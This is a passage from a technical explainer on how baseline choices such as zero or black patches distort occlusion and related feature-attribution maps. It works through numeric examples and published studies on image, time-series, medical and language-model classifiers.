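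Ancona and colleagues scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes 0 a mid-grey in photographs. In their handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1. Setting a stroke pixel to 0 therefore removed only half of its contrast with the background, and setting a background pixel to 0 added a mark with half the contrast of a stroke.

Other kinds of input give zero other meanings:

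| Input | What 0 means |
|---|---|
| Photograph, 0 to 255 or 0 to 1 | black |
| Photograph, −1 to 1 | mid-grey |
| Photograph, ImageNet normalisation | the dataset's mean colour |
| Standardised time series | the average value |
| Word, as a list of learned numbers | a point that need not match any word |
| DNA, one-hot | no letter |
| Pressure coefficient | ambient pressure |

One-hot encoding represents each DNA letter by four numbers, a single 1 and three 0s. A might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and C (0, 1, 0, 0). Four zeros mean that the position holds no letter, so replacing a letter with them is close to literally removing it. But a real sequence has a letter at every position, so the training data may never have included four zeros, unless the model's designers also used them for letters the sequencing machine could not read.

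Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, standardised their time series by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They note that replacing a value with zero then replaces it with the sample mean. This mean can differ from the background level of the series. Some of their artificial series consist of noise around 0 with one stretch raised by 2. In one test, the two classes differ only in the length of that stretch, which covers 20% of the series in one class and 40% in the other, so the means are about 0.4 and 0.8. If an analyst standardises each series separately, a zero baseline stands for a different original value in each class, and neither is the background level of 0.

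### The argument for zero

Ancona and colleagues give a reason for choosing zero that comes from the network itself. A typical unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function g:

unit's output = g(w_1·z_1 + w_2·z_2 + … + bias)

If all the inputs are 0, the weighted sum is 0 whatever the weights. Without a bias, the unit's output is g(0), which is 0 for two common nonlinear functions, tanh and ReLU (which turns negative numbers into 0). The next layer then receives only zeros, and so on up to the logits. The all-zero input is neutral in the sense that every class gets a logit of exactly 0, and a softmax would give them all the same probability.

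Most trained networks have biases, but Ancona and colleagues report that the output for an all-zero input is often still near zero, and call the choice of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary". The argument also depends on the nonlinear function. Sigmoid returns 0.5 for an input of 0, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, returns about 0.69. Networks built from these functions can favour a class on an all-zero input even without biases.

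A more serious limit for occlusion is that the argument concerns an input made up entirely of zeros, not a patch of zeros in a real photograph. Suppose part of a network detects edges by computing the difference between two neighbouring pixels:

f(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|

The function f has no biases, and f(0, 0) = 0, so it meets both of the argument's conditions. In an evenly coloured area with a = b = 5, the output is also 0, because there is no edge. Covering a with a zero changes the pair to (0, 5), which creates an edge and raises the output to 5. The score for a is therefore −5, as if a had been evidence against an edge.

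In a linear model, setting one position to zero removes that feature's term and leaves the others unchanged, so the argument extends to patches. It doesn't extend to networks in general, even if we ignore how a trained network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

### Features already at the baseline

Ancona and colleagues also point out that any baseline is ambiguous. It has to be a possible input value, so a real feature can have the same value that stands for a missing one. As we saw with Occlusion-1, such a feature always scores 0.

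This blindness occurs even in the simplest models. Take f = 2a + 3b with the input (0, 5), which gives an output of 15. Three baselines produce three sets of scores:

| Baseline | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | −8 | 3 |
| 5 | −10 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, feature a appears irrelevant, although the model gives it a weight of 2. With a baseline of 4, a has the larger absolute score. Its score is negative because the output is 8 lower with a at its actual value of 0 than it would be with a at 4. A baseline of 5 gives b a score of zero instead, because replacing a feature with the value it already has changes nothing, whichever constant is used. All three rows are correct, since each compares the input with a different alternative.

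The same happens in nonlinear models. Ancona and colleagues show that an Occlusion-1 score equals the feature's value x_i multiplied by the average gradient as that feature moves from 0 to x_i. For any other baseline b_i, the difference x_i − b_i replaces x_i in the product. When the feature equals its baseline, the score is 0 however strongly the model responds to other values of the feature.

If a photograph's pixel values run from 0 to 1, a zero patch on a black dog may barely change the image, so the map can understate the coat's importance. After ImageNet normalisation, a zero patch is brownish-grey, so it would stand out on the dog but might disappear against a wall of that colour. In one-hot DNA, a position that holds C already has zeros for A, G and T. Setting the four numbers to zero one at a time can therefore give a nonzero score only to C, even if a G there would have strongly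 changed the model's output.

The scale also helps explain why Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the handwritten zero in the previous section. Integrated Gradients multiplies by x_i − b_i too, so with a zero baseline, the empty pixels could receive a nonzero score only because Ancona and colleagues had encoded the background as −1. On a scale from 0 to 1, those pixels would all have scored 0, and Integrated Gradients would have agreed with Occlusion-1 there.

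### A change of units

A second failure appears when the same data arrive in different units. Suppose an analyst adds 10 to both inputs of f = 2a + 3b and corrects the model to match:

f = 2a + 3b − 50

The input (0, 5) becomes (10, 15), and the output is still 20 + 45 − 50 = 15. The two versions give the same output for every input. But with a baseline of 0, the scores change from (0, 15) to (20, 45), because 0 on the new scale corresponds to −10 on the old one.

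Shifting the inputs can change the scores, but multiplying them by a constant and dividing the weights by it does not, because 0 still represents the same quantity. For example, zero rainfall is 0 in both millimetres and inches. Converting temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes what a zero baseline represents, since 0°F is about −18°C.

With photographs, the meaning of a zero baseline can change without anyone noticing. Some developers normalise the image before passing it to the network, and others build the normalisation into the model as its first step. The predictions are identical, but a baseline of 0 gives mean-colour patches in the first case and black patches in the second.

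Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this kind of shift into a test. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. Only the first layer's biases differed:

new bias = old bias − w·m

where w stands for a unit's weights and m for the shift, here −1 for every pixel. The new biases cancel the shift exactly, so the two networks make the same predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should also give them the same maps, a requirement they call input invariance.

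Integrated Gradients failed the test with a zero baseline. It passed when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifts with the data. But it failed with this baseline too when the researchers replaced the constant shift with a checkerboard pattern. The checkerboard changes some pixels more than others, so a single lowest value can't match the shift.

Kindermans and colleagues did not test occlusion, but the outcome for a zero baseline follows from the input values. Their two networks classify every digit identically, yet different pixels would score 0 in each. In the first network, 0 is the background, so covering a pixel erases any ink there and every background pixel scores 0. In the second, 0 is a full-strength stroke, so covering a pixel adds ink and the pixels in the middle of a stroke score 0.

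If the analyst shifts the baseline along with the data, the scores agree again. In the example with a and b, a baseline of 10 on the new scale restores (0, 15), and a baseline shifted pixel by pixel would also correct for the checkerboard. The disagreement is therefore arguably not a fault of occlusion, since zero stands for a different value on each scale. But the analyst has to know about the shift, and someone who queries a closed model over the internet may not know how it prepares its inputs.

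Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a partial remedy. Subtracting the mean cancels a constant shift, because the mean shifts by the same amount. Zero then always means the average, although a feature at its average still gets an attribution score of 0.

Sarpong and Commey list the all-zero input as a common reference, along with the population mean, samples from the training data and references designed for one type of input. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that a study should report its reference with the attribution map. If the baseline is 0, the report is incomplete without the scale of the input.

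### A zero with a physical meaning

In some fields, zero corresponds to a state that an expert would recognise. Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable damage detection based on aerodynamic pressure measurements*, studied networks that detect damage in a metal beam. The beam carried a wing section in a wind tunnel, and the researchers weakened the beam with saw cuts across up to half its width. The networks used 1.5-second recordings from 37 pressure sensors on the wing to tell six conditions apart.

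The first baseline was zero everywhere, intended as a pressure coefficient of 0. This coefficient compares the pressure at a sensor with that of the undisturbed air, so 0 means ambient pressure and no aerodynamic load. This is a more sensible reference than a black photograph because it has an exact physical meaning.

The study used Integrated Gradients, so its baseline was a whole recording at ambient pressure. An occlusion window over a single sensor would instead set one point on the wing to ambient pressure and leave the points right beside it under full wind load, which is much harder to interpret physically.

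The meaning of zero also depends on the scale. Franz and colleagues standardised each sample before passing it to the network, but did not specify whether the zeros were on the original scale or the standardised one. Suppose a sample's pressure coefficients have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. After standardisation, ambient pressure (a coefficient of 0) becomes (0 + 0.5)/0.4 = 1.25, and 0 represents the sample's average pressure, so an all-zero baseline meant as "no load" would represent a typical load.

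On the all-zero input, the networks' accuracy fell to 16.7%, which is chance for six classes. This does not show that the baseline was neutral, because a network gives the same answer to every all-zero sample. If the six classes are equally common, that answer is right one time in six, even when the network predicts it with near certainty. To check for neutrality, an analyst has to look at the logits or probabilities.

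Franz and colleagues also tried a baseline that replaced each sensor's signal with its average over time. This keeps the pressure differences between sensors and removes only the fluctuations. With this baseline, each sensor's total attribution lay mostly between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with roughly −2 to 2 for the zero baseline, and the high scores spread over more sensors. Given only these averages, the networks were still about 50% accurate with the wing at an angle of 0° and 62% accurate at 8°. The averages evidently contained much of the evidence, so attributions measured against them could reflect only what the fluctuations added. An engineer who wants to know whether a network relies on vibration might prefer this baseline to zero, even though zero is the more natural physical state.

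### Absence in medical data

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on image classifiers, connects the choice of baseline to "missingness", or what it means for a feature to be absent. This can be awkward to define in medicine, because some diseases consist of something missing.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of manometry, which records pressure along the gullet as a patient swallows. Normally, a wave of muscle contraction appears as a band of high pressure. In some patients the wave is absent, and the recording shows low values where the band should be. A baseline of zero then resembles the disease. The factor x_i − b_i is close to zero in the region that matters most, so the method gives little attribution to the evidence of disease.

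The absence of a disease can be defined in two ways. A baseline has basic missingness if the model's output for the disease is close to neutral, which is what a zero baseline is meant to achieve. Semantic missingness also requires the baseline to be a plausible medical input and to stay close to the patient's own scan. Such a baseline is a counterfactual, a version of the scan as it might look without the disease.

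Geiger and colleagues used two kinds of generative model to produce these healthy versions, and compared them with simpler baselines on three types of data. They measured the share of total attribution that fell outside the region annotated as diseased:

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| All ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Average of healthy scans | 81% | 91% | 83% |
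| Best result with generated healthy versions | 72% | 85% | 60% |

The generated baselines did best on all three, but most of the attribution still fell outside the annotated region. The all-zero baseline did far better than the all-ones baseline on the brain scans and slightly worse on the chest X-rays, so how well it worked depended on the kind of scan. The average healthy scan was no better than zero on the brain scans, which suggests that an average of healthy scans can still be a poor comparison for a particular patient.

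The experiments concern path attribution methods, mainly Integrated Gradients, so the percentages do not apply to occlusion. Some of the reasoning still applies. If a recording is already at zero where the contraction is absent, occluding that region with zeros also gives it a score of 0.

The maps also localise disease better because this baseline can hide other features the network relies on. Geiger and colleagues prove that with a perfect counterfactual, one that differs from the scan only in the diseased features, Integrated Gradients gives every other feature a score of 0. As in the linear example, healthy tissue scores 0 because it is already at the baseline, whether or not the network relies on it. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of its X-rays, because that hospital treats more severe cases. If the generated healthy version keeps the label,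 the label will score 0, and the map will look medically convincing without revealing the network's mistake.

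## Why an out-of-distribution baseline corrupts the scores

Covering part of a photograph with a black square removes the content underneath and also adds the square. An occlusion score measures the model's response to both changes together, although most people read it as the effect of the removal alone.

### Splitting the score

To separate the two effects, we need a version of the photograph with the content gone and no square in its place. One way to get it is to refill the window with something that could plausibly have been there. For a patch of sky, this might be sky from a similar scene, with a little more cloud. Many refills are plausible, so we average the output over them and call the average r_k for window k. It is one way to give a value to F(x_S), the prediction from the visible features alone. The score then splits into

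f(x) − f(x_k) = [f(x) − r_k] + [r_k − f(x_k)]

where x is the intact input and x_k is the occluded input. The difference f(x) − r_k is the information removed, meaning the change in output when plausible alternatives replace the actual content. The difference r_k − f(x_k) is the artefact response, the further change when the baseline patch replaces those alternatives. They add up to the full score because r_k cancels.

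In an invented example, a classifier gives a "dog" logit of 8.0 to a photograph of a dog against the sky. An analyst covers one window of sky and one window over the dog's ear.

| Window | Intact | Plausible refill, average | Baseline patch | Score | Information removed | Artefact response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Ear | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

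Replacing the ear with different content would have lowered the logit by 2.0, and replacing the sky with different sky would hardly have changed it. But the all-zero patch itself lowers it by a further 2.9 in the sky and only 0.5 on the ear. The map therefore ranks the sky above the ear as evidence for the dog, although covering the ear removed 20 times as much information.

The patch would do less damage if the artefact response were the same everywhere. If it were 2.9 in both windows, the sky would score 3.0 and the ear 4.9, which is the right order. Adding the same number to every window's score never changes the ranking, and after Captum's averaging, every feature's score is higher by that number. The map could still mislead, because the ear would look only 1.6 times as important as the sky. Also, a window whose content had been lowering the logit by 1.0 would score −1.0 + 2.9 = 1.9,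 as if that content were evidence for the dog.

Two windows swap ranks only when the gap in artefact response is larger than the opposite gap in information removed. In the example, the sky's artefact response is 2.4 higher than the ear's, but its value for information removed is only 1.9 lower, so the sky ranks above the ear.

### Why the artefact response varies

A larger version of the earlier edge detector shows why the artefact response is unlikely to be constant. Suppose the logit for "clear sky" falls by 0.01 for each unit of brightness difference between neighbouring pixels, because a clear sky has few edges. In an area with an even brightness of 5, a plausible refill also has a brightness of 5, so the information removed is 0. A 15 by 15 patch of zeros in this area has 60 pairs of neighbouring pixels across its border, each with a difference of 5. The logit therefore falls by 60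 × 5 × 0.01 = 3.0, and the whole drop is artefact response.

The same calculation gives other results for other patches:

| Patch of zeros | Pairs across the border | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15, brightness 5 around it | 60 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 15 by 15, brightness 1 around it | 60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 15 by 15, in a corner of the image, brightness 5 | 30 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 30 by 30, brightness 5 around it | 120 | 5 | 6.0 |

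The scores range from 0.6 to 6.0, although none of the patches removes any information. The response depends on the patch's size, its position, its contrast with the surroundings and the length of the new edges. A single map normally uses one window size, but Captum trims the last windows at the edges of the image, so patch size can vary even within one map. In a real photograph, overlapping windows would blend these scores into a smooth map that was strongest over bright areas, and an analyst could easily conclude that the classifier had learned to use those areas.

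For a class that edges favour, such as "fence", the artefact response would be negative, as it was for the edge detector.

Training could at least have produced this model's response to edges. But a black square can also put the input out of distribution, where the network's prediction is not necessarily cautious. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which a handwritten-digit classifier could give a prediction with 91% confidence for an image of random noise. The paper argues that occluded images can cause the same kind of overconfidence, which then affects the attribution map.

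### A network with a known answer

It is hard to check how much of a map reflects a trained network's response to artefacts, because nobody knows in advance which features the network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show that even a carefully designed dataset doesn't solve this problem. They trained a network to distinguish two pictures, one with a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, the other with a round object in the centre and another at the lower right. The network classified both correctly. But when they showed it the objects separately, it classified the ones near the edge correctly every time and the central ones only half the time, no better than chance. It had learned to ignore the central objects, so a map that highlighted them would have been wrong even though it looked sensible.

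Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they knew exactly which pixels it counted. The network finds the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches (triangles, squares or circles) on a dark grey background with an RGB value of (20, 20, 20). Every patch has its own colour, and each pixel inside it has a 50% chance of taking that colour and otherwise keeps the background colour. The logit for a colour is the number of pixels that have it.

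To detect a colour, the network checks the three values of each pixel separately. A check returns 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and the network combines the checks as

C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

where I_R, I_G and I_B are the results for red, green and blue. Three matches give 3 − 2 = 1, and two matches give 0. If the target colour is (255, 127, 0), a pixel with the value (255, 127, 1) doesn't count at all. The later layers add up the matches for each colour.

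In this basic form, the network ignores every colour that it does not count. Trained networks often give unintended outputs for unfamiliar inputs, so Zhang and colleagues added extra channels to imitate this. Each of these channels computes

R = ReLU(1 − ΣC)

where the sum covers the detectors for the four target colours and the background. R is 0 for every colour in the dataset and 1 for any other colour. The extra channels feed into the counting layers through random connections, so a pixel of an unknown colour shifts the logits unpredictably. On images from the dataset, the channels stay at 0 and the network is 100% accurate.

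### Black patches on a dark background

Black (0, 0, 0) differs from the background (20, 20, 20) by less than 8% of the brightness range, and the two are hard to tell apart by eye, but the extra channels respond to black exactly as they would to bright pink. If a 5 by 5 window covers only background, filling it with the background colour leaves the image unchanged, so the score is 0. Filling it with black creates 25 pixels of an unknown colour, and the logits change even though the window hid nothing that the network counts.

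The next table shows what can happen, using invented values for the random connections. Each black pixel lowers the winning colour's logit by 0.2 at the first position and raises it by 0.5 at the second.

| Window over | Winning pixels hidden | Score with (20, 20, 20) | Effect of 25 black pixels on the logit | Score with (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Winning patch | 12 | 12 | +12.5 | −0.5 |

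Occluding with black patches makes the empty background look like evidence for the winning colour, and the pixels that produced the result look like weak evidence against it.

Zhang and colleagues tested both baselines against the known answer. For the black baseline they used a window of 5 by 5 pixels across all three colour values, with a stride of 3, and recorded the change in the logit. They judged each map by its precision, the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and its recall, which measures how much of the known answer the map recovers. The F1 score combines the two:

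F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method needed an F1 score of 0.5 to pass. Occlusion failed with the black baseline but passed with the true background as its baseline, which gave it notably higher precision. This fits the explanation above, since attribution on the empty background directly lowers precision. The paper plots the F1 scores without giving exact numbers, but it ranks eight methods by how well they found the pixels of the winning colour, and occlusion with the black baseline came sixth.

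The extra channels were active in this test, since the black baseline "causes unpredicted model behavior", according to an appendix. The network's design also supports this conclusion. Without the channels, the network would not respond to black, just as it does not respond to the background, so both baselines would produce the same map. The artefact response must therefore account for the whole difference between passing and failing.

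This also explains why occlusion with the black baseline was one of the few methods in the test that gave negative attributions. The winning logit is a count, so hiding pixels can only lower it or leave it unchanged, unless the extra channels raise it.

Occlusion moves from sixth to second of eight in a later appendix, but this change doesn't measure the effect of the channels. The appendix's heading, "without Unseen Data Effect", uses the researchers' name for the channels' influence and suggests that the channels are switched off. According to the text below it, however, the network keeps them. The ranking also uses a different answer key, which includes pixels of the losing colours as evidence against the winner.

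Passing the test did not require an accurate map. About half of the pixels inside a patch are background, and a 5 by 5 window can't separate them from their coloured neighbours. With the same window and the true background as the baseline, a coloured pixel deep inside the winning patch would score about 13 on average, counting itself and the coloured half of the other 24 pixels in the window, while a background pixel next to it would score about 12. Precision couldn't rise much above 0.5, so the F1 score would stay near two thirds even with perfect recall.

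A second hand-built network confirms that the window can cause errors even when the baseline is right. The network counts white pixels on a black background, so zero is the true background value, and returns the remainder after dividing the count by 30. With 100 white pixels, the output is 10. If a window hides 12 of them, 88 remain and the output rises to 28, which gives the window a score of −18. On this network, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline found the relevant pixels almost perfectly, and occlusion did worse.

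Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both networks are much simpler than trained ones. The colour detectors also require exact matches, so a difference of one brightness level has the same effect as a difference of 200. A trained network would probably respond more gradually, so a baseline close to the background colour might do less harm.

### The case for the black patch

One objection is that the scores are correct. The dog classifier's logit does fall from 8.0 to 5.0 when a black square covers the sky, and an explanation of a model should arguably describe the model's behaviour even when it is strange.

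Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept much of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Hooker and colleagues had argued that when a model performs worse on altered inputs, researchers can't tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the features changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

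Sometimes an analyst wants to measure the response to the patch itself. An engineer worried about mud on a camera lens, for example, should cover part of the image with something that looks like mud and record the output. The 2.9 in the sky window would then be part of the answer, since the mud will be there in practice. But the classifier's response to a black square doesn't help explain which parts of the photograph led it to see a dog, because the photograph contained no black square.

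Hase and colleagues similarly argue that someone who hears that a feature was "important" will assume the score reflects what the model learned to treat as evidence. If accidents of training shape the score instead, the explanation is "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey something other than what people expect. The two such influences they name are the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and the model's prior, meaning the tendencies its design gives it before it has seen any data.

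Their example uses the language model BERT. Suppose researchers train it further to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explain its predictions by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every input is one word long, so all inputs are identical after the replacement, and every score depends on the same number, the model's output for the placeholder alone. The placeholder never occurred in the sentiment data, so the further training had no examples from which to set this number.

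With invented numbers, two training runs could agree on every word and still give very different explanations:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for *good* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "positive" for *awful* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "positive" for the placeholder | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Score of *good* | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Score of *awful* | −0.45 | −0.85 |

In the second run, *good* appears to have almost no influence, although the model is just as confident in its classification. The same could happen in the colour-counting network. New random connections for the extra channels would not change its output for any image in the dataset, because those channels stay at 0 there, but they would change the occlusion map made with the black baseline.

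Explanations can differ between training runs without being wrong, because two runs can learn to use different features. For example, another run of the network that ignored the central objects might have relied on them, and a correct map would then have to change. Accidents of training distort an explanation only when they change the response to the patch but not the use of real content. Hase and colleagues leave it to later research to measure how much of a typical score comes from such accidents. They recommend including inputs with missing words in training, so that the model learns from data how to respond to them.

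### True to the model or true to the data

A related debate concerns Shapley values, which need a prediction for every set of visible features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish several ways to define this prediction. The conditional definition averages the output over inputs that share the visible values, so the hidden features stay consistent with the visible ones. The interventional definition draws the hidden features from a reference distribution, regardless of the visible ones. Occlusion with a fixed baseline is the simplest interventional case, where the reference distribution contains only one input. The two definitions agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

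The difference matters even for a model with two inputs, a and b, that returns a and ignores b. Suppose a and b are always equal in the data, their average is 0, and both are 1 in the input under explanation. The methods give these results:

| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a baseline of 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion with a conditional refill | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 1 | 0 |
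| Shapley values, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a conditional refill, hiding *a* has no effect because the refill can recover *a* from *b*. For the same reason, the conditional Shapley values give *b* half the credit, although the model never uses *b*. The fixed baseline correctly identifies *a*, but it does so by running the model on *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, a combination that never occurs in the data. This model handles that combination correctly, but a trained network might not.

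Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the better definition depends on how the scores will be used. For example, someone who wants to know which entries in a loan application affect a bank's model needs scores that are true to the model, so an entry that the model ignores should get 0. A biologist who uses a model to look for genes linked to a disease may prefer scores that are true to the data, because a gene can be informative even if the model used a closely related one instead.

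The two-part split has the same problem. Given the rest of the dog's head, the most plausible content for the ear window is another ear. If most refills contained one, r_k might be 7.8 instead of 6.0, and the information removed would be only 0.2, even for a classifier that depended heavily on ears. The split separates out the effect of the patch, but a low value for the information removed is as ambiguous as a zero score in Occlusion-1, because the surroundings may carry the same information.

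The colour-counting network is a more extreme case. If a window in the middle of a red-speckled patch gets a plausible refill, about half of the new pixels will also be red, so the average output will hardly change even though the network counts every red pixel. Filling the window with (20, 20, 20) gives the expected score of about 12, but a 5 by 5 block with no red pixels would occur there by chance only about once in 34 million blocks. This unlikely fill works because the network does not respond to the background colour. A trained network may have no such neutral value.

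Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants an attribution to have. This describes the disagreement over a and b well, since each set of scores follows from a reasonable definition. But a baseline can still give wrong scores when the question has a definite answer, as the black baseline did when the researchers asked which pixels the colour-counting network counted.

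An analyst who chooses plausible refills can still only estimate r_k. Qiu and colleagues warn that images completed by a generative model can look realistic to people but still be out of distribution for the classifier. The estimate of r_k would then also contain an artefact response.

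## How large the distortion is in trained models

The colour-counting network responded wrongly to black patches because its designers had built that response into it. Ordinary networks learn their responses in training. Jain, Salman and colleagues measured these responses in image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They use the term missingness bias for a systematic shift in predictions, often towards certain classes, caused by how an analyst blanks out features.

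### Black patches on photographs

Jain and colleagues mainly compared two networks of similar size, both trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 26 million adjustable weights. ViT-S, with 22 million, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens. Training included random crops and flips of the photographs, but no blacked-out patches.

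The test used 10,000 other photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For ResNet-50, the researchers painted the chosen patches black. For ViT-S, they dropped the corresponding tokens, so the network received fewer tokens and no black pixels. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using a saliency map from a ResNet-50 as a rough guide to relevance.

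In one example, both networks recognised a flatworm in the intact photograph. When some patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S still labelled it a flatworm, except in one case, where it predicted "sea slug". A grid of black squares looks a little like a crossword, and Jain and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 was classifying the pattern of squares instead of what remained of the animal.

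The same thing happened across the dataset. With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly across classes. The researchers also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how far each new label was from the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the photograph.

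Some mistakes are natural when half a photograph is missing, so these results alone don't separate the artefact response from the loss of information, but two others help. ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. Another ResNet-50, trained on photographs with half the patches blacked out, kept its original predictions far more often in the same test. Both models received the same remaining pixels, so those pixels contained enough evidence for many of the labels that the first model lost. The second model may have learned to use other features, though.

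The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with black patches. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so much of the difference comes from the network itself. Dropping the patches instead of blacking them out reduced the bias further.

For ResNet-50, filling the patches with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. The mean-colour result matters for anyone who uses Captum's default baseline on normalised photographs, where zero is the mean colour. Blurring the patches produced less bias, but it also removes less information, since people could still roughly recognise objects in a fully blurred photograph. The researchers found similar bias in other convolutional networks, including VGG-16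 and Inception v3, and when they used irregular regions instead of squares.

### What happens to the explanations

Jain and colleagues used LIME, a popular relative of occlusion, to see how the bias affects attributions. LIME blanks a random set of patches, records the logit of the original class, and repeats this many times (1,000 per photograph in this study). It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the logit from which patches are visible, and uses each patch's weight as its score.

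They ran LIME with eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of highest-scoring patches by dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 patches have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. Two random lists of 20 from 196 patches would share about two, for a similarity of roughly 0.05.

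For ResNet-50, the lists for different colours agreed hardly more than random lists did. An analyst who switched from a black baseline to a green one would often get a different explanation of the same prediction. The ViT-S lists always agreed when the researchers dropped patches, but only because a dropped patch has no colour, so this agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

The researchers then removed the highest-scoring patches and counted how many predictions changed. They compared four rankings: the network's own LIME scores, scores from a copy trained with another random seed, scores from the other type of network, and random scores. On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, removing patches by the network's own scores changed the most predictions, followed by the copy's scores, and the other two rankings had little effect. After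 ResNet-50 was trained on blacked-out photographs, using its own scores also changed the most predictions.

The ResNet-50 result means that neither the LIME scores nor this way of checking them was dependable on that network. It doesn't prove that the scores were meaningless, because the test itself used black patches, and their effect may have hidden real differences between the rankings.

### Turning the skew into a number

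Jain and colleagues summarised the skew in predictions with entropy. If q_c is the share of blanked inputs that the model assigns to class c, the entropy is

H = −Σ_c q_c · ln q_c

With 1,000 equally common labels it is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If every photograph gets the same label, it is 0.

Sridhar and colleagues use a measure that compares blanked inputs with clean ones, and they credit it partly to the 2022 study. With p_c as the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, it is

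missingness bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of class frequencies. It is 0 when blanking leaves the frequencies unchanged, and it rises when predictions move towards classes that were rare on clean inputs.

If the clean predictions are spread evenly over C classes, every p_c is 1/C and the KL divergence simplifies to ln C − H, which is the loss of entropy. For example, if blanking narrows the model's predictions from 1,000 equally common labels to 100 equally common ones, the entropy falls from 6.9 to 4.6 and the bias is 2.3.

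The measure only counts labels over a whole dataset, so it can miss errors. If blanking turns 50 cats into dogs and 50 dogs into cats, the label frequencies stay the same and the bias is 0.

The bias can also be high when the model isn't responding to any artefact. If 60% of patients are ill and an analyst blanks every feature, the best guess for each patient is "ill". Even a perfect classifier would then go from labelling 60% of patients "ill" to labelling 100% of them that way, and its bias would be ln(1/0.6) = 0.51.

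### Medical models in 2026

Sridhar and colleagues measured this bias on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for tables. Only the image tests used an all-zero baseline. For the other tests, they replaced words in the questions with the placeholder UNKWORDS and missing values in the tables with the mean.

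The uncorrected models gave these results, averaged over different shares of blanked features:

| Data | Dataset | Replacement | Missingness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Brain MRI | zeros | 0.118 |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert | zeros | 0.170 |
| Breast tissue images | BreakHis | zeros | 0.187 |
| Exam questions | MedQA | placeholder word | 0.161 |
| Exam questions | MedMCQA | placeholder word | 0.189 |
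| Clinical records | PhysioNet | mean | 0.117 |
| Breast tumour measurements | Breast Cancer | mean | 0.102 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | Cardiotocography | mean | 0.106 |

The brain scans fall into four classes, three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". If the four were equally common in predictions on clean scans, a bias of 0.118 would mean one class rising from 25% to 47.5% of predictions while the others fell to 17.5% each (assuming natural logarithms). With only two equally common classes, the same bias would mean one rising from 50% to about 74%. The table shows that the problem extends beyond black pixels, but it doesn't rank the datasets by how badly blanking affects them, because the same bias can mean different shifts when the number of classes differs.

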